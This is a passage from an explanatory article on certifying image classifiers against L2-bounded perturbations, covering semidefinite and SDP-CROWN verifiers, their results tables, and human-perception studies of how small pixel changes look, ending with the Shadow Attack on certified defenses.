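That is enough to solve the example with 100 ReLUs. Write yᵢ for the output of ReLU i, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ for the entries of P that stand for xᵢ² and yᵢ². The third ReLU condition says that the entry for xᵢyᵢ equals Yᵢ. The rule about squares then gives Yᵢ² ≤ XᵢYᵢ, so Yᵢ ≤ Xᵢ. The same rule gives yᵢ² ≤ Yᵢ. Therefore

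Σyᵢ² ≤ ΣYᵢ ≤ ΣXᵢ ≤ 1

and Σyᵢ can't exceed 10. The relaxation's bound is −10, the true minimum.

Neurons are also coupled under per-pixel limits, because they share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues give an example in which two inputs each range from −ε to ε, and the quantity to maximise is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum is 2ε. Bounding each ReLU separately with a line gives an upper bound of 3ε, while the semidefinite relaxation gives (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε. For a single ReLU, the linear bound is tighter than the semidefinite one. They also prove that, for networks with random weights, the gap between the linear and semidefinite relaxations grows with the square root of the dimension. An L2 limit couples the neurons further, because all the inputs share one perturbation budget.

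A comparison by Chiu and colleagues on a small MNIST network supports this explanation. At an L2 radius of 1, α-CROWN certified 1.5% of images. A linear-programming verifier that used the exact L2 ball at the input and the tightest intervals linear programming could find certified only 9%. The reported figure for BM-Full, a semidefinite verifier, was 53%, close to the 54% of images that withstood attack. Tighter intervals therefore explain little of the gap between α-CROWN and BM-Full.

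However, the 53% is probably slightly too high. A later test of the same network at the same radius found that only 50.5% of pictures withstood attack, and valid certificates can't cover more than that. If both tests used the same 200 pictures, at least five of BM-Full's 106 certificates are wrong. The semidefinite verifier would still certify far more pictures than the linear one.

### The cost of a full semidefinite relaxation

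The matrix P has a row and a column for every neuron, so a full matrix for ConvLarge's 65,546 neurons would have about 4.3 billion entries. Solution time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so a network with twice as many neurons takes about eight times as long to solve.

BM-Full took about 18 minutes per picture on the small MNIST network, which has 994 neurons including its inputs. At the same rate of growth, one picture on ConvLarge would take about ten years. Even with specialised solvers, Chiu and colleagues consider these methods impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

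### SDP-CROWN adds one parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) keeps the backward pass of bound propagation and changes only the offsets. If a layer's ReLU outputs have coefficients c and bound propagation has chosen a slope g, the best possible offset is the minimum of c·ReLU(x) − g·x over the L2 ball. SDP-CROWN applies a semidefinite relaxation only to this small minimization problem.

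Chiu and colleagues then take the dual of the relaxed problem, a companion problem in which every permitted choice of variables gives a valid lower bound. Nearly all of its variables have a best value that a formula gives directly. The one left over is λ, the multiplier attached to the L2 limit. For a ball of radius ρ around x̂, their Theorem 4.1 gives the offset

h(g, λ) = −½ [λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ]

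φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0}

Any positive λ gives a valid certificate. A bad choice only makes the bound looser, so the program can search for a good λ by gradient ascent while it adjusts α. For a layer of n neurons, SDP-CROWN has one parameter, while a full semidefinite relaxation has about n².

In the example with 100 ReLUs, ρ = 1, x̂ = 0, cᵢ = −1 and gᵢ = −½. This gives φᵢ = min{−½, −½, 0} = −½, so ‖φ‖₂² = 100 × ¼ = 25 and

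h = −½(λ + 25/λ)

With λ = 1, the offset is −13. The best choice is λ = 5, which gives h = −½(5 + 5) = −5. The new bound is

F(x) ≥ −½ Σxᵢ − 5 ≥ −5 − 5 = −10

This is exact. Chiu and colleagues prove that the best λ always gives the tightest possible offset for a single layer of ReLUs when the ball is centred at zero. In that case, the offset improves by at most a factor of √n, and this example reaches that maximum. They have no such guarantee for other centres or deeper networks, where they measured the improvement by experiment.

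Deeper layers need a ball around their preactivations too. SDP-CROWN centres this ball on the clean image's preactivations and calculates its radius by multiplying the input radius by the Lipschitz constants of the preceding layers. The ball therefore stays small only if those constants are close to 1.

Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained all their test networks to have small Lipschitz constants. They first trained each network normally, then trained a new copy to reproduce its outputs while penalising large constants. This lowered accuracy considerably. A small convolutional network for MNIST classified 87.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 98.5% for the same design without this training.

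### Geometric loss

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how to certify networks that haven't had this special training. They trace the remaining looseness to two sources. The first, which they call geometric loss, arises when the verifier encloses the true set of preactivations in a larger, simpler shape.

Multiplying by a weight matrix generally turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. For example, a layer that computes ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 1½x₁ − ½x₂ turns a disc of radius 1 into a tilted ellipse with semi-axes of 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc with the same centre that encloses this ellipse has 2.6 times its area. SDP-CROWN can also use an ellipse aligned with the axes, but its usual formula gives one with 1.6 times the area, compared with 1.4 times for the smallest enclosing box aligned with the axes.

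These differences are small in two dimensions. In a real layer, the weights may shrink some directions far more than others. The enclosing ellipsoid can then be hundreds of times too wide in the narrow directions, which makes its semidefinite bound of little use.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN, the new method, keeps the tilted shape. It describes the preactivations as Wx + b for all x in the previous layer's set, where b is the layer's added constant. This description is exact at the first layer. Deeper layers carry over any error in the previous layer's set, but multiplying by W adds none.

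Using the tilted shape exactly would again require a semidefinite constraint on a large, dense matrix. In effect, the program needs a number at least as large as the greatest eigenvalue of a matrix M built from WᵀW. SDP-CROWN gets one by treating every direction as if the layer stretched it by the maximum amount. The new method uses the rows of M instead: no eigenvalue can exceed the largest value of

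Mᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|

for any positive scaling factors l, which the program adjusts to lower the result.

This is quick to calculate for convolutions because most entries of M are zero. Two input values interact only if some position of the filter covers both. With a 4×4 filter, each value interacts only with others in a 7×7 neighbourhood, across the input channels. The graphics card can calculate the nonzero entries without building the full matrix.

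### Functional loss

The second source is functional loss, which arises when the linear bound is looser than the enclosing shape allows. SDP-CROWN takes its slope g from bound propagation, which computes it for a box, and correcting the offset doesn't always make up for a poor slope.

The problem appears in the 100-ReLU example when every x̂ᵢ is −0.5 instead of 0 and the radius is still 1. Most values now stay negative, and F is lowest when the whole perturbation budget goes to one value. This raises that value from −0.5 to 0.5, so the true minimum of F is −0.5.

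Each interval now runs from −1.5 to 0.5, and the upper line is ReLU(xᵢ) ≤ 0.25xᵢ + 0.375. Since Σxᵢ is at most −50 + 10 = −40, the three bounds are:

| Method | Slope gᵢ | Best λ | Offset h | Lowest g·x in the ball | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | −0.25 | – | −37.5 | 10 | −27.5 |
| SDP-CROWN, slope taken from bound propagation | −0.25 | 2.5 | −15 | 10 | −5 |
| SDP-CROWN formula, free slope | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

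The improved offset removes most of the error, but the bound is still ten times too low. Setting the slope to zero makes the bound exact. The 2025 paper already mentioned that a program could adjust the slope directly, and affine-image SDP-CROWN does this for every layer, along with λ and the other parameters.

### How many pictures the new methods certify

The results below come from Chiu and colleagues' 2026 tests, which used the 2025 networks and five others without Lipschitz regularisation. The second column is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The other columns are percentages of test pictures, with the last showing the share that withstood attack.

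| Network and L2 radius | Constant | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 40.5 | 29 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 1.21 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 24/255 | 0.99 | 7.5 | 20 | 39 | 49 | 51.5 | 54 | 55.5 |
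| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 5.13 | 2.5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 514 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 325 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 632 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |

On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, the new method with branch and bound certifies 141 of the 200 pictures and leaves four undecided, while SDP-CROWN certifies 127 and leaves 18 undecided. The new method is also faster, taking 14 seconds per picture compared with 39 for SDP-CROWN on the same machine.

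On ConvLarge, the rise from 63.5% to 66.5% comes mainly from better linear bounds over the enclosing balls, not from the tilted shape. For networks with small Lipschitz constants, the new method used the same balls as SDP-CROWN, which were already nearly tight. Branch and bound adds the remaining four points of the improvement.

The tilted shape helps on networks with large Lipschitz constants, although the tests used it only for the first layer. CNN-A-Adv, an adversarially trained network, has a constant of 632. At a limit of 32/255, a Lipschitz certificate requires the top score to exceed every other score by about 112, and it certified none of the pictures. SDP-CROWN certified 9%, fewer than BICCOS. The new method certified 39.5% on its own and 49% with branch and bound.

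CNN-A and CNN-A-Adv have the same layers, so comparing them shows how much training for small constants reduces accuracy and robustness. CNN-A classifies 62% of clean pictures correctly and withstands attacks on 55.5% at 24/255. CNN-A-Adv classifies 70.5% correctly and withstands attacks on 63.5% at the larger radius of 32/255. Although CNN-A-Adv is more robust, SDP-CROWN could prove little about it. The new method still leaves 29 of the 200 pictures undecided for CNN-A-Adv and takes 49 seconds per picture on average.

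The method has been tried only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks of at most seven layers, and it supports only ReLU. Chiu and colleagues leave to future work other activation functions, other architectures, and enclosing shapes that combine information from several layers.

### What these radii cover

Spread evenly across the image, ConvLarge's L2 radius of 8/255 allows each value to change by only about 0.14 levels out of 255. Its certificates therefore don't cover even a uniform brightness shift of one level, the smallest that an ordinary image file can store. A radius of 32/255 allows 0.58 levels, which is still too small.

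These L2 radii also allow little change in exposure or blur. For the picture with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.3, a radius of 8/255 allows an exposure change of 0.11%. It allows a three-pixel blur of one full-height edge only if the two sides differ in brightness by less than 2/255. The mildest defocus blur in CIFAR-10-C changes images by an average L2 distance of about 14 times ConvLarge's radius and more than three times CNN-A-Adv's.

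Better verifiers alone won't close this gap. Even a perfect verifier could certify at most four more pictures for ConvLarge at 8/255, because the network already misclassifies the other uncertified pictures or attacks on them succeed. At larger radii, more neurons become unstable and every relaxation loosens, though the 2026 method's bounds deteriorate much more slowly than SDP-CROWN's on networks with large constants. Covering even mild blur with an L2 ball would require networks that withstand attacks at much larger radii and verifiers whose bounds stay tight at those radii. The 2026 paper gives a different reason for wanting better L2 verifiers: they could certify changes in the latent space of a generative model, where distance isn't measured in pixels.

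## Does a small L2 distance mean that two images look alike?

An L2 certificate with a radius too small to cover blur or lighting changes would still be useful if every image in the ball looked like the original to a person, because it would prove that changes nobody can see don't alter the network's answer. Many researchers take this link between norms and perception for granted. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks by a pixel norm such as L2 or L∞. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, and half used it because other papers did.

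### The same changes in a different order

The L2 norm adds up squared changes, so it stays the same if the changes are moved to other pixels or if an increase is replaced with an equal decrease.

Suppose 900 pixels of a 224×224 colour picture get brighter by 14 levels out of 255 in all three colours. The L2 norm of this change is about 2.9, just under the usual limit of 3. Few viewers will notice the change if the pixels are scattered over a photograph of gravel, but people can read a letter that the same number of pixels form on a clear sky, with strokes five pixels wide and 180 pixels long in total.

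The L2 distance between two images depends only on the difference between them, so adding the same faint mark to any image produces the same distance. People, however, find the mark much harder to see against a busy texture than against a flat surface. A per-pixel limit has the same weakness, because the largest change is the same size wherever it occurs.

An attacker can make a few large changes to an image or many small ones. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat studied this choice in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), using an L1 limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute changes. They added a cap on the change to any single value. With caps of at most 32/255, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, although the median largest change fell by 80%. In separate ImageNet tests, some capped perturbations also left images closer to the original by LPIPS, a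 learned image distance fitted to human judgements. But at equal L1 norm, a more even change has a smaller L2 norm, so these results don't show how different two changes of equal L2 norm can look.

### Pictures with equal error

Two altered pictures at the same L2 distance from an original also have the same mean squared error, so older work on image quality applies to L2 distance too. In *Mean Squared Error: Love It or Leave It?*, Wang and Bovik (2009) examine how well mean squared error works for comparing a distorted signal with the original.

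*Why the obvious metric is the wrong one*, an interactive university demonstration, adjusts five distortions until they all have the same mean squared error. Making every pixel 40 levels brighter gives an error of 40² = 1,600 but leaves the picture intact. A blur with the same error permanently destroys detail. The demonstration also scores the distortions with SSIM, the structural similarity index, which slides a small window over both pictures and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern. The five SSIM scores span most of the index's range.

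However, an error of 1,600 is large. On a 224×224 colour picture, it corresponds to an L2 norm of 61, about 20 times the budget of 3. The demonstration shows that L2 distance is a poor measure of image quality for errors that large, but two pictures separated by a much smaller L2 distance might still always look alike.

### When people first notice a change

Sen and colleagues tested smaller changes by finding the point at which people first notice them. If a pixel norm matched perception, all just-noticeable changes to a given picture would have the same norm, whatever the kind of change.

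The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299×299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step, and stopped when they could only just tell the changed picture from the original. They could go back to the original at any time. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the data from the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

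Each photograph was changed in ten ways. Eight of the changes altered a chosen set of values by equal amounts, raising dark values and lowering light ones. The other two were adversarial perturbations computed against Inception V3, an image classifier. Pressing the arrow key then made these perturbations stronger or weaker.

For the macaw picture, participants noticed one of the adversarial perturbations at a median L2 norm of about 1,049, with pixel values from 0 to 255. They noticed a uniform change to every value at a median of about 4,402. With pixel values from 0 to 1, these norms are 4.1 and 17.3. The attention checks suggest that people could miss their intended stopping point by a step or two, but two steps alter the norm of the uniform change by about 4, far less than the gap of 13 between the medians.

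The table converts several more of the reported medians to L2 norms on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Picture and change | Values changed | Median change when noticed, in levels | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 288 | 31 | 2.1 |
| Panda, 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 3.8 |
| Panda, central 101×101 square | 30,603 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Panda, whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 19.3 |
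| Cat, central 8×12 rectangle | 288 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Cat, around the eyes, red only | 288 | 37 | 2.5 |
| Cat, scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 62 | 4.1 |
| Cat, central 101×101 square | 30,603 | 12 | 8.2 |

For the panda image, the L2 norm of a just-noticeable change varies by a factor of nine. An L2 ball small enough to exclude the scattered dots would also exclude nearly all the whole-picture changes that nobody noticed.

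The two red-only changes to the cat are the clearest evidence that arrangement matters. Both alter 288 red values by equal amounts, so at the same strength they have the same size under any norm that ignores position. Yet the median participant noticed the change around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered one at 62, a difference that switching to another such norm would not explain. Sen and colleagues expected this result, since people look at eyes.

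What participants noticed in the panda image also contradicted every norm. Changing the whole picture includes changing the central square, so at equal strength its norm is larger. Yet participants noticed the change to the square at a lower strength, 6 levels instead of 9.5. Sen and colleagues suggest that the square's edge, which a change to the whole picture lacks, stood out against the black-and-white animal.

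Of the measures they tried, the 3-norm best approximated people's judgements. It is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes, and it penalises large single changes more than L2 does but less than a per-pixel limit (L∞) does. Across the four panda changes in the table, the 3-norm varies by a factor of 3.3, while L2 and L∞ each vary by a factor of more than nine. SSIM and distances between the internal features of Inception V3 didn't match people's judgements either.

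Three photographs are a small sample, and the participants knew to expect a change and could compare the altered picture with the original. People who see only the altered picture would probably notice less. But these limitations affect the thresholds more than the differences between thresholds.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) describes a search for adversarial examples in which a person repeatedly picks the candidates that look most like the original image. Different people's judgements of closeness were consistent, but their choices could differ from a ranking by L1 norm. The search also found similar-looking adversarial examples for networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations. The study made comparisons with the L1 and L∞ norms but not L2, so it doesn't show how well L2 would have done.

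### Changes that alter what people see

People can notice that an image has changed and still see the same object, so its true label can stay the same. A certificate therefore requires only that no change within the L2 limit makes people see a different object. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how far a small L2 change can alter the category that people report.

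The experiments used 224×224 colour images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and focused on L2 budgets of up to 30. An attack program computed each perturbation on one of four versions of the ResNet-50 classifier, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Some perturbations were meant to make the model choose any wrong category, and others to make it choose a particular one.

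The 119 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen, and then nine buttons labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Gaziv and colleagues used simple trials with blue circles and triangles to measure how often each person answered carelessly, and corrected the results for this.

At a budget of 30, perturbations from the model trained with a budget of 3 led people to report a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When a perturbation targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Perturbations from the ordinary model had little effect on people, although they easily changed the model's classifications. The disruption to people's judgments varied little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing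 alone doesn't explain it.

The targeted effect persisted without familiar test pictures. It reached 51% with pictures of the same nine kinds of animal taken from a different source, and 55% with arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. Starting from pure noise gave 70%, though the resulting pictures were often unconvincing for some categories.

Other changes of the same size had much less effect. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random perturbations with a norm of up to 30 don't affect how well people recognize objects. Blending the original with a real picture from the target category also had no effect up to that norm. A change with a norm of 30 can therefore produce harmless grain, a faint double exposure or what looks like a different animal.

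Results at a budget of 30 do not show that pictures inside today's certified balls often look like other objects, because certified radii are much smaller. The largest radius that Cohen and colleagues list for ImageNet is 3, where they certified 12% of test pictures. The customary radius for Lipschitz networks is 36/255, less than 1/200 of 30. Spread evenly, a norm of 30 changes each value by 20 levels, and it is nearly a quarter of the typical distance of 130 between two unrelated ImageNet pictures.

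Gaziv and colleagues also report the smallest budget at which people chose the target category more than 10% of the time. For the most effective model, it was about 9, still three times the largest of those certified radii. Causing the same disruption in people took roughly twice the perturbation it took in a comparable robust model. A better model of human vision might produce smaller changes that work, so 9 is an upper estimate of the smallest effective budget.

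### When a certified radius is too large

If a perturbation of L2 norm 30 makes people see a bird instead of a dog, a network should change its answer too, but a certificate of radius 30 around the dog image would prove that it doesn't. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) develops this into a general argument against large radii.

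Let x₂ be the nearest picture to x that has a different true label, and let ε* be its distance from x. If a network gives the same answer for every picture within some radius larger than ε*, it mislabels x₂. Tramèr and colleagues call x₂ an invariance adversarial example. A smaller radius avoids this error but may exclude another picture, x₁, that shows the same thing as x but is further away than x₂. The network can then fail on x₁ in the ordinary way, by changing an answer that should stay the same.

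A moderate change in brightness can have a larger L2 norm than erasing a small object. Any radius that allows the brightness change then also allows the erasure. Such pairs of changes usually exist under L2, and when they do, every radius either excludes some images that look like the original or includes some that don't.

A better distance would solve the problem only if it always placed pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as classifying the pictures perfectly, because a program that had it could label any new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

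The L2 evidence from Tramèr and colleagues is an illustration with two ImageNet pictures. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes a change of L2 norm 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry takes 22. Random noise of the same norm leaves both animals recognizable. The paper calls this noise imperceptible, which seems generous, because at 224×224 pixels a norm of 19 corresponds to a typical change of 12 levels per color value, enough to make a smooth background look grainy.

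The human study in the same paper used L0, which counts changed pixels, and L∞, so it did not measure L2. For the L∞ part, one of the researchers altered 50 handwritten digits from MNIST by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. For 88% of the altered images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. A network with a certified accuracy of 87% under the same limit disagreed with the judges on 88% of the altered images. The certificates were mathematically valid, but they guaranteed that the network would keep labels that people no longer accepted.

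Changes of this kind can have an L2 norm of up to 11.2, far above the L2 budgets of 0.3 and 1 that Chiu and colleagues use for MNIST, so the study doesn't show that L2 certificates at those budgets have the same fault.

Excessive robustness can go unnoticed because certified accuracy treats the original label as correct throughout the ball. It counts a network as correct for still answering 3 after a change has turned the 3 into a 5. A dataset may also contain crude clues that survive large changes. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, even though people don't recognise an 8 that way. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often on the altered examples, but networks trained to resist large L∞ changes still agreed less often than an ordinary network did.

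### How close different digits can be

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* objects to L2 because harmless noise can have a larger norm than a change of digit. This objection is also about labels. The ball is meant to extend a known label to as many nearby pictures as possible, including visibly altered ones, so that researchers can test a network on them without asking people to label each one. The norm is not intended there as a model of human perception.

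In the survey's comparison of MNIST digits, the closest two images from different classes under L2 are a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. The harmless noise has a larger L2 norm, 4.8. Under L∞, the noise has a norm of 0.3, and the closest two images from different classes are 0.76 apart.

The distance of 2.83 also limits certified radii. If a network labels both digits correctly, their certified balls can't overlap, because a picture in both would need two labels. The two radii therefore add up to at most 2.83, so at least one is no larger than 1.41. The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 1 are below 1.41, as is the radius of 1.25 that smoothing methods have reached.

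But the distance between the closest pair in a dataset can make a norm look safer than it is. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand and changed people's answers at an L∞ norm of 0.4, about half the L∞ distance between the closest pair. Even at 0.3, the same norm as the noise, 26% of the hand-made changes succeeded. Someone altering digits by hand under an L2 limit might likewise turn a 4 into a 9 with a norm well below 2.83. The case for preferring L∞ is therefore weaker than it looks from these distances.

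### What budget is small enough?

The best defence of an L2 limit requires only that the limit be small enough that every image within it looks the same as the original, or at least keeps its label. The norm doesn't have to rank changes as people would. Images that look similar to the original but fall outside the limit are a separate problem.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence for this defence. The researchers computed image perturbations to disturb neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, which helps recognise objects. They then asked 50 people whether two pictures were identical, showing each for 100 milliseconds with a short gap between them. With perturbations of L2 norm 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were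 right 97.4% of the time when the pictures were obviously different, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

The monkey's neurons did respond to perturbations of norm 1, so Guo and colleagues found changes that affect a primate visual system but that people can't reliably detect, at least in a brief look. They designed the perturbations to disturb neurons and didn't try to make them visible, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can detect other changes of norm 1.

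Most perturbations with a small L2 norm leave an image looking much the same, but some are easy to see. A random perturbation of norm 3 on a 224×224 colour picture looks like noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels, and nearly all perturbations of that norm are spread about as evenly. But a certificate also covers the rare perturbations that are concentrated in a few pixels. Guo and colleagues note that turning one pixel from black to white has a norm of 1.73, which on a photograph of the night sky would look like a new star.

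The following table shows how strong a change each L2 budget allows in a large colour picture when the change is confined to a 10×10-pixel patch and is equal across the three colour channels.

| L2 budget | One pixel, in levels | Patch, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 147 | 15 |
| 3 | 255 (full range) | 44 |

At a limit of 36/255, even a concentrated change would be hard to see in most photographs. At a limit of 1, the perturbations that Guo and colleagues tested are not visible, but a careful viewer could probably see a patch 15 levels brighter than the clear sky around it. A limit of 3 allows plainly visible marks. Some widely spread changes also become noticeable at a norm of about 3. The adversarial perturbation that people first noticed on the macaw changed each value by about 2 levels on average, as a perturbation with a norm of 3 does on a 224×224 picture.

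Larger budgets are easier to justify if the aim is only to preserve the label. In the human experiments, clear changes of category occurred at norms several times larger than 3, and the object in most ImageNet pictures covers thousands of pixels. Erasing an object of k pixels that differs from its background by c in every colour channel takes a norm of c√(3k). With c = 0.3, a budget of 3 can erase at most 33 pixels, and a budget of 1 at most three.

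A few pixels can change the correct answer for a street scene. Suppose each lamp of a distant traffic light covers four pixels. Switching off a pure red lamp and switching on a pure green one changes eight values by 1, which gives a norm of 2.83. A network certified at a radius of 3 around the red-light image must give the same answer for both images. If its task is to read the light, one of those answers is wrong. For such a task, the smallest detail that can change the correct answer limits how large a sensible radius can be.

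Experiments on large photographs don't give a threshold for small ones. Sen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people categorised altered thumbnails differently even though the changes had equal norms, including L2 norms. On a 32×32 colour picture, the usual L2 budget of 0.5 lets one pixel change by 74 levels in all three colours. This change can leave a visible speck when the picture is enlarged, but it can't erase a single pixel that differs from its background by 0.3 in every colour.

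## What does an L2 certificate say about images that look alike but lie far apart?

Many images that look like the original lie outside the certified L2 ball, so the certificate doesn't cover them. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, gives the example of a slight rotation or shift. People can hardly see the change, but the distance is large under L2 and similar norms because these norms compare images pixel by pixel.

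### Moving a picture by one pixel

Take a 224×224 colour picture of vertical stripes, each w pixels wide, with contrast c between light and dark. Move the whole pattern one pixel to the right. Inside a stripe, each pixel receives the value its neighbour had, which is the same. Only the first column of each stripe changes, from light to dark or from dark to light. One value in every w therefore changes by c, and the L2 norm is

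‖δ‖₂ = c√(n/w)

| Pattern | L2 norm of a one-pixel shift | Norm at contrast 0.5 | Largest contrast within a radius of 3, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes 1 pixel wide | 388c | 194 | 2.0 |
| Stripes 4 pixels wide | 194c | 97 | 3.9 |
| Stripes 16 pixels wide | 97c | 48 | 7.9 |
| One full-height edge | 25.9c | 13 | 29 |

For the finest stripes, a one-pixel shift swaps light and dark everywhere. At a contrast of 0.5, the shifted picture is further from the original (194) than two unrelated ImageNet pictures typically are from each other (130). Shifting the stripes by a second pixel restores the original picture and brings the distance back to zero, so L2 distance doesn't grow steadily with the size of the shift.

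Photographs are smoother than stripes, so a one-pixel shift changes them less, but the L2 distance is still large. If the values have standard deviation s and neighbouring values have correlation ρ, the shift has a norm of about s√(2(1 − ρ)n). With s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.95, that is 37 for the large picture. Even with ρ = 0.99 it is 16, more than five times the largest L2 budget in common use on ImageNet.

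A one-pixel shift also produces a much larger L2 distance than a mild blur. The shift moves each wave in the picture sideways without changing its amplitude, so for a wave with a period of p pixels, the difference between the original and shifted waves has 2 sin(π/p) times the original amplitude. At a period of 32 pixels this is 20%, whereas a three-pixel box blur removes 1.3% of the amplitude. Photographs have most of their energy in long-period waves, which a shift changes much more than a mild blur does.

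*Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) reports a test in which people judged which of two pictures was closer to a reference. None of the participants changed their choice after a one-pixel shift, which the paper calls imperceptible. The paper also cites an earlier finding that such a shift can change a classifier's top prediction, so some of the changes that a certificate does not cover do cause errors.

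### Crops, tints and gradual shading

Cropping two pixels from each side of a picture and enlarging the rest back to full size moves everything near the border by almost two pixels and leaves the centre in place. For a full-height edge near the left side, this shift alone has an L2 norm of about 37c, where c is the edge's contrast, or about 9 at a contrast of 0.25.

When colour or brightness changes smoothly, every pixel instead adds a small amount to the norm, as in uniform brightening. Raising all red values by 10 levels and lowering all blue values by 10 gives a photograph a slightly warmer tint and has a norm of 12.4. A gradual change in brightness, from 13 levels darker at the left border to 13 levels brighter at the right, has a norm of about 11.

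Some attacks exploit the fact that people are less sensitive to some colour changes than to others. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack that limits a standard measure of perceived colour difference, which allows changes with a larger norm to remain invisible. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes an attack that separates brightness from colour and shifts only the colour. The attack changed the network's predictions, and a test with human viewers supported the claim that the changes are hard to see.

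### Other distances have trouble with small movements too

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement that gives reason for caution about blaming L2 for this and switching to a distance closer to human vision. The team attacked models that answer questions about pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, then compared the attacked pictures with the originals using LPIPS (the learned distance fitted to human judgements) and SSIM.

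| Change | LPIPS (lower means more similar) | SSIM (higher means more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack, up to 8/255 per value | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The harmless crop is further from the original than the average attack on both measures. The LPIPS gap is small, and in two of the 12 combinations of model and test set, the attack's average LPIPS distance was higher than the crop's. Still, an LPIPS limit loose enough to allow the crop would also allow a typical attack.

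LPIPS copes with movement better than older measures. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) tested how well several distances predict whether people can tell two 64×64 pictures apart, then repeated the test with one picture of each pair shifted. With a two-pixel shift, the score of MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales, fell by about 18 points. The scores of two versions of LPIPS fell by about seven and three points, and that of the paper's own measure fell by less than one.

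A one-pixel shift still made LPIPS reverse some of its rankings in the test, although no person reversed any. *E-LPIPS* (2019) also shows how to construct pairs of pictures that look completely different but are close by LPIPS, and pairs that look nearly identical but are far apart by that measure.

### The Shadow Attack

An attacker needs only one picture that looks like the original, lies outside the ball, and is misclassified by the network. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which searches for a misclassified picture that also receives a large certificate of its own.

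For a picture x and a wrong class ȳ, the attack searches for a change δ that minimises

loss(x + δ, ȳ) + λ₁ · C(δ) + λ₂ · TV(δ) + λ₃ · D(δ)

The loss is low when the network confidently chooses ȳ, and the three λs weight the penalties. C grows with the average change in each colour channel, which discourages drastic colour shifts. TV, the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring values of δ, so it favours smooth changes. D grows when the changes to red, green and blue differ, so it favours lightening or darkening a pixel over recolouring it. The result resembles soft shading over the picture. The attack tries many wrong classes and keeps the most successful one.

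A smooth change can be large in L2 without looking rough. In the left-to-right brightness change described above, neighbouring values differ by about a tenth of a level, compared with about eight levels on average in random noise of the same norm.

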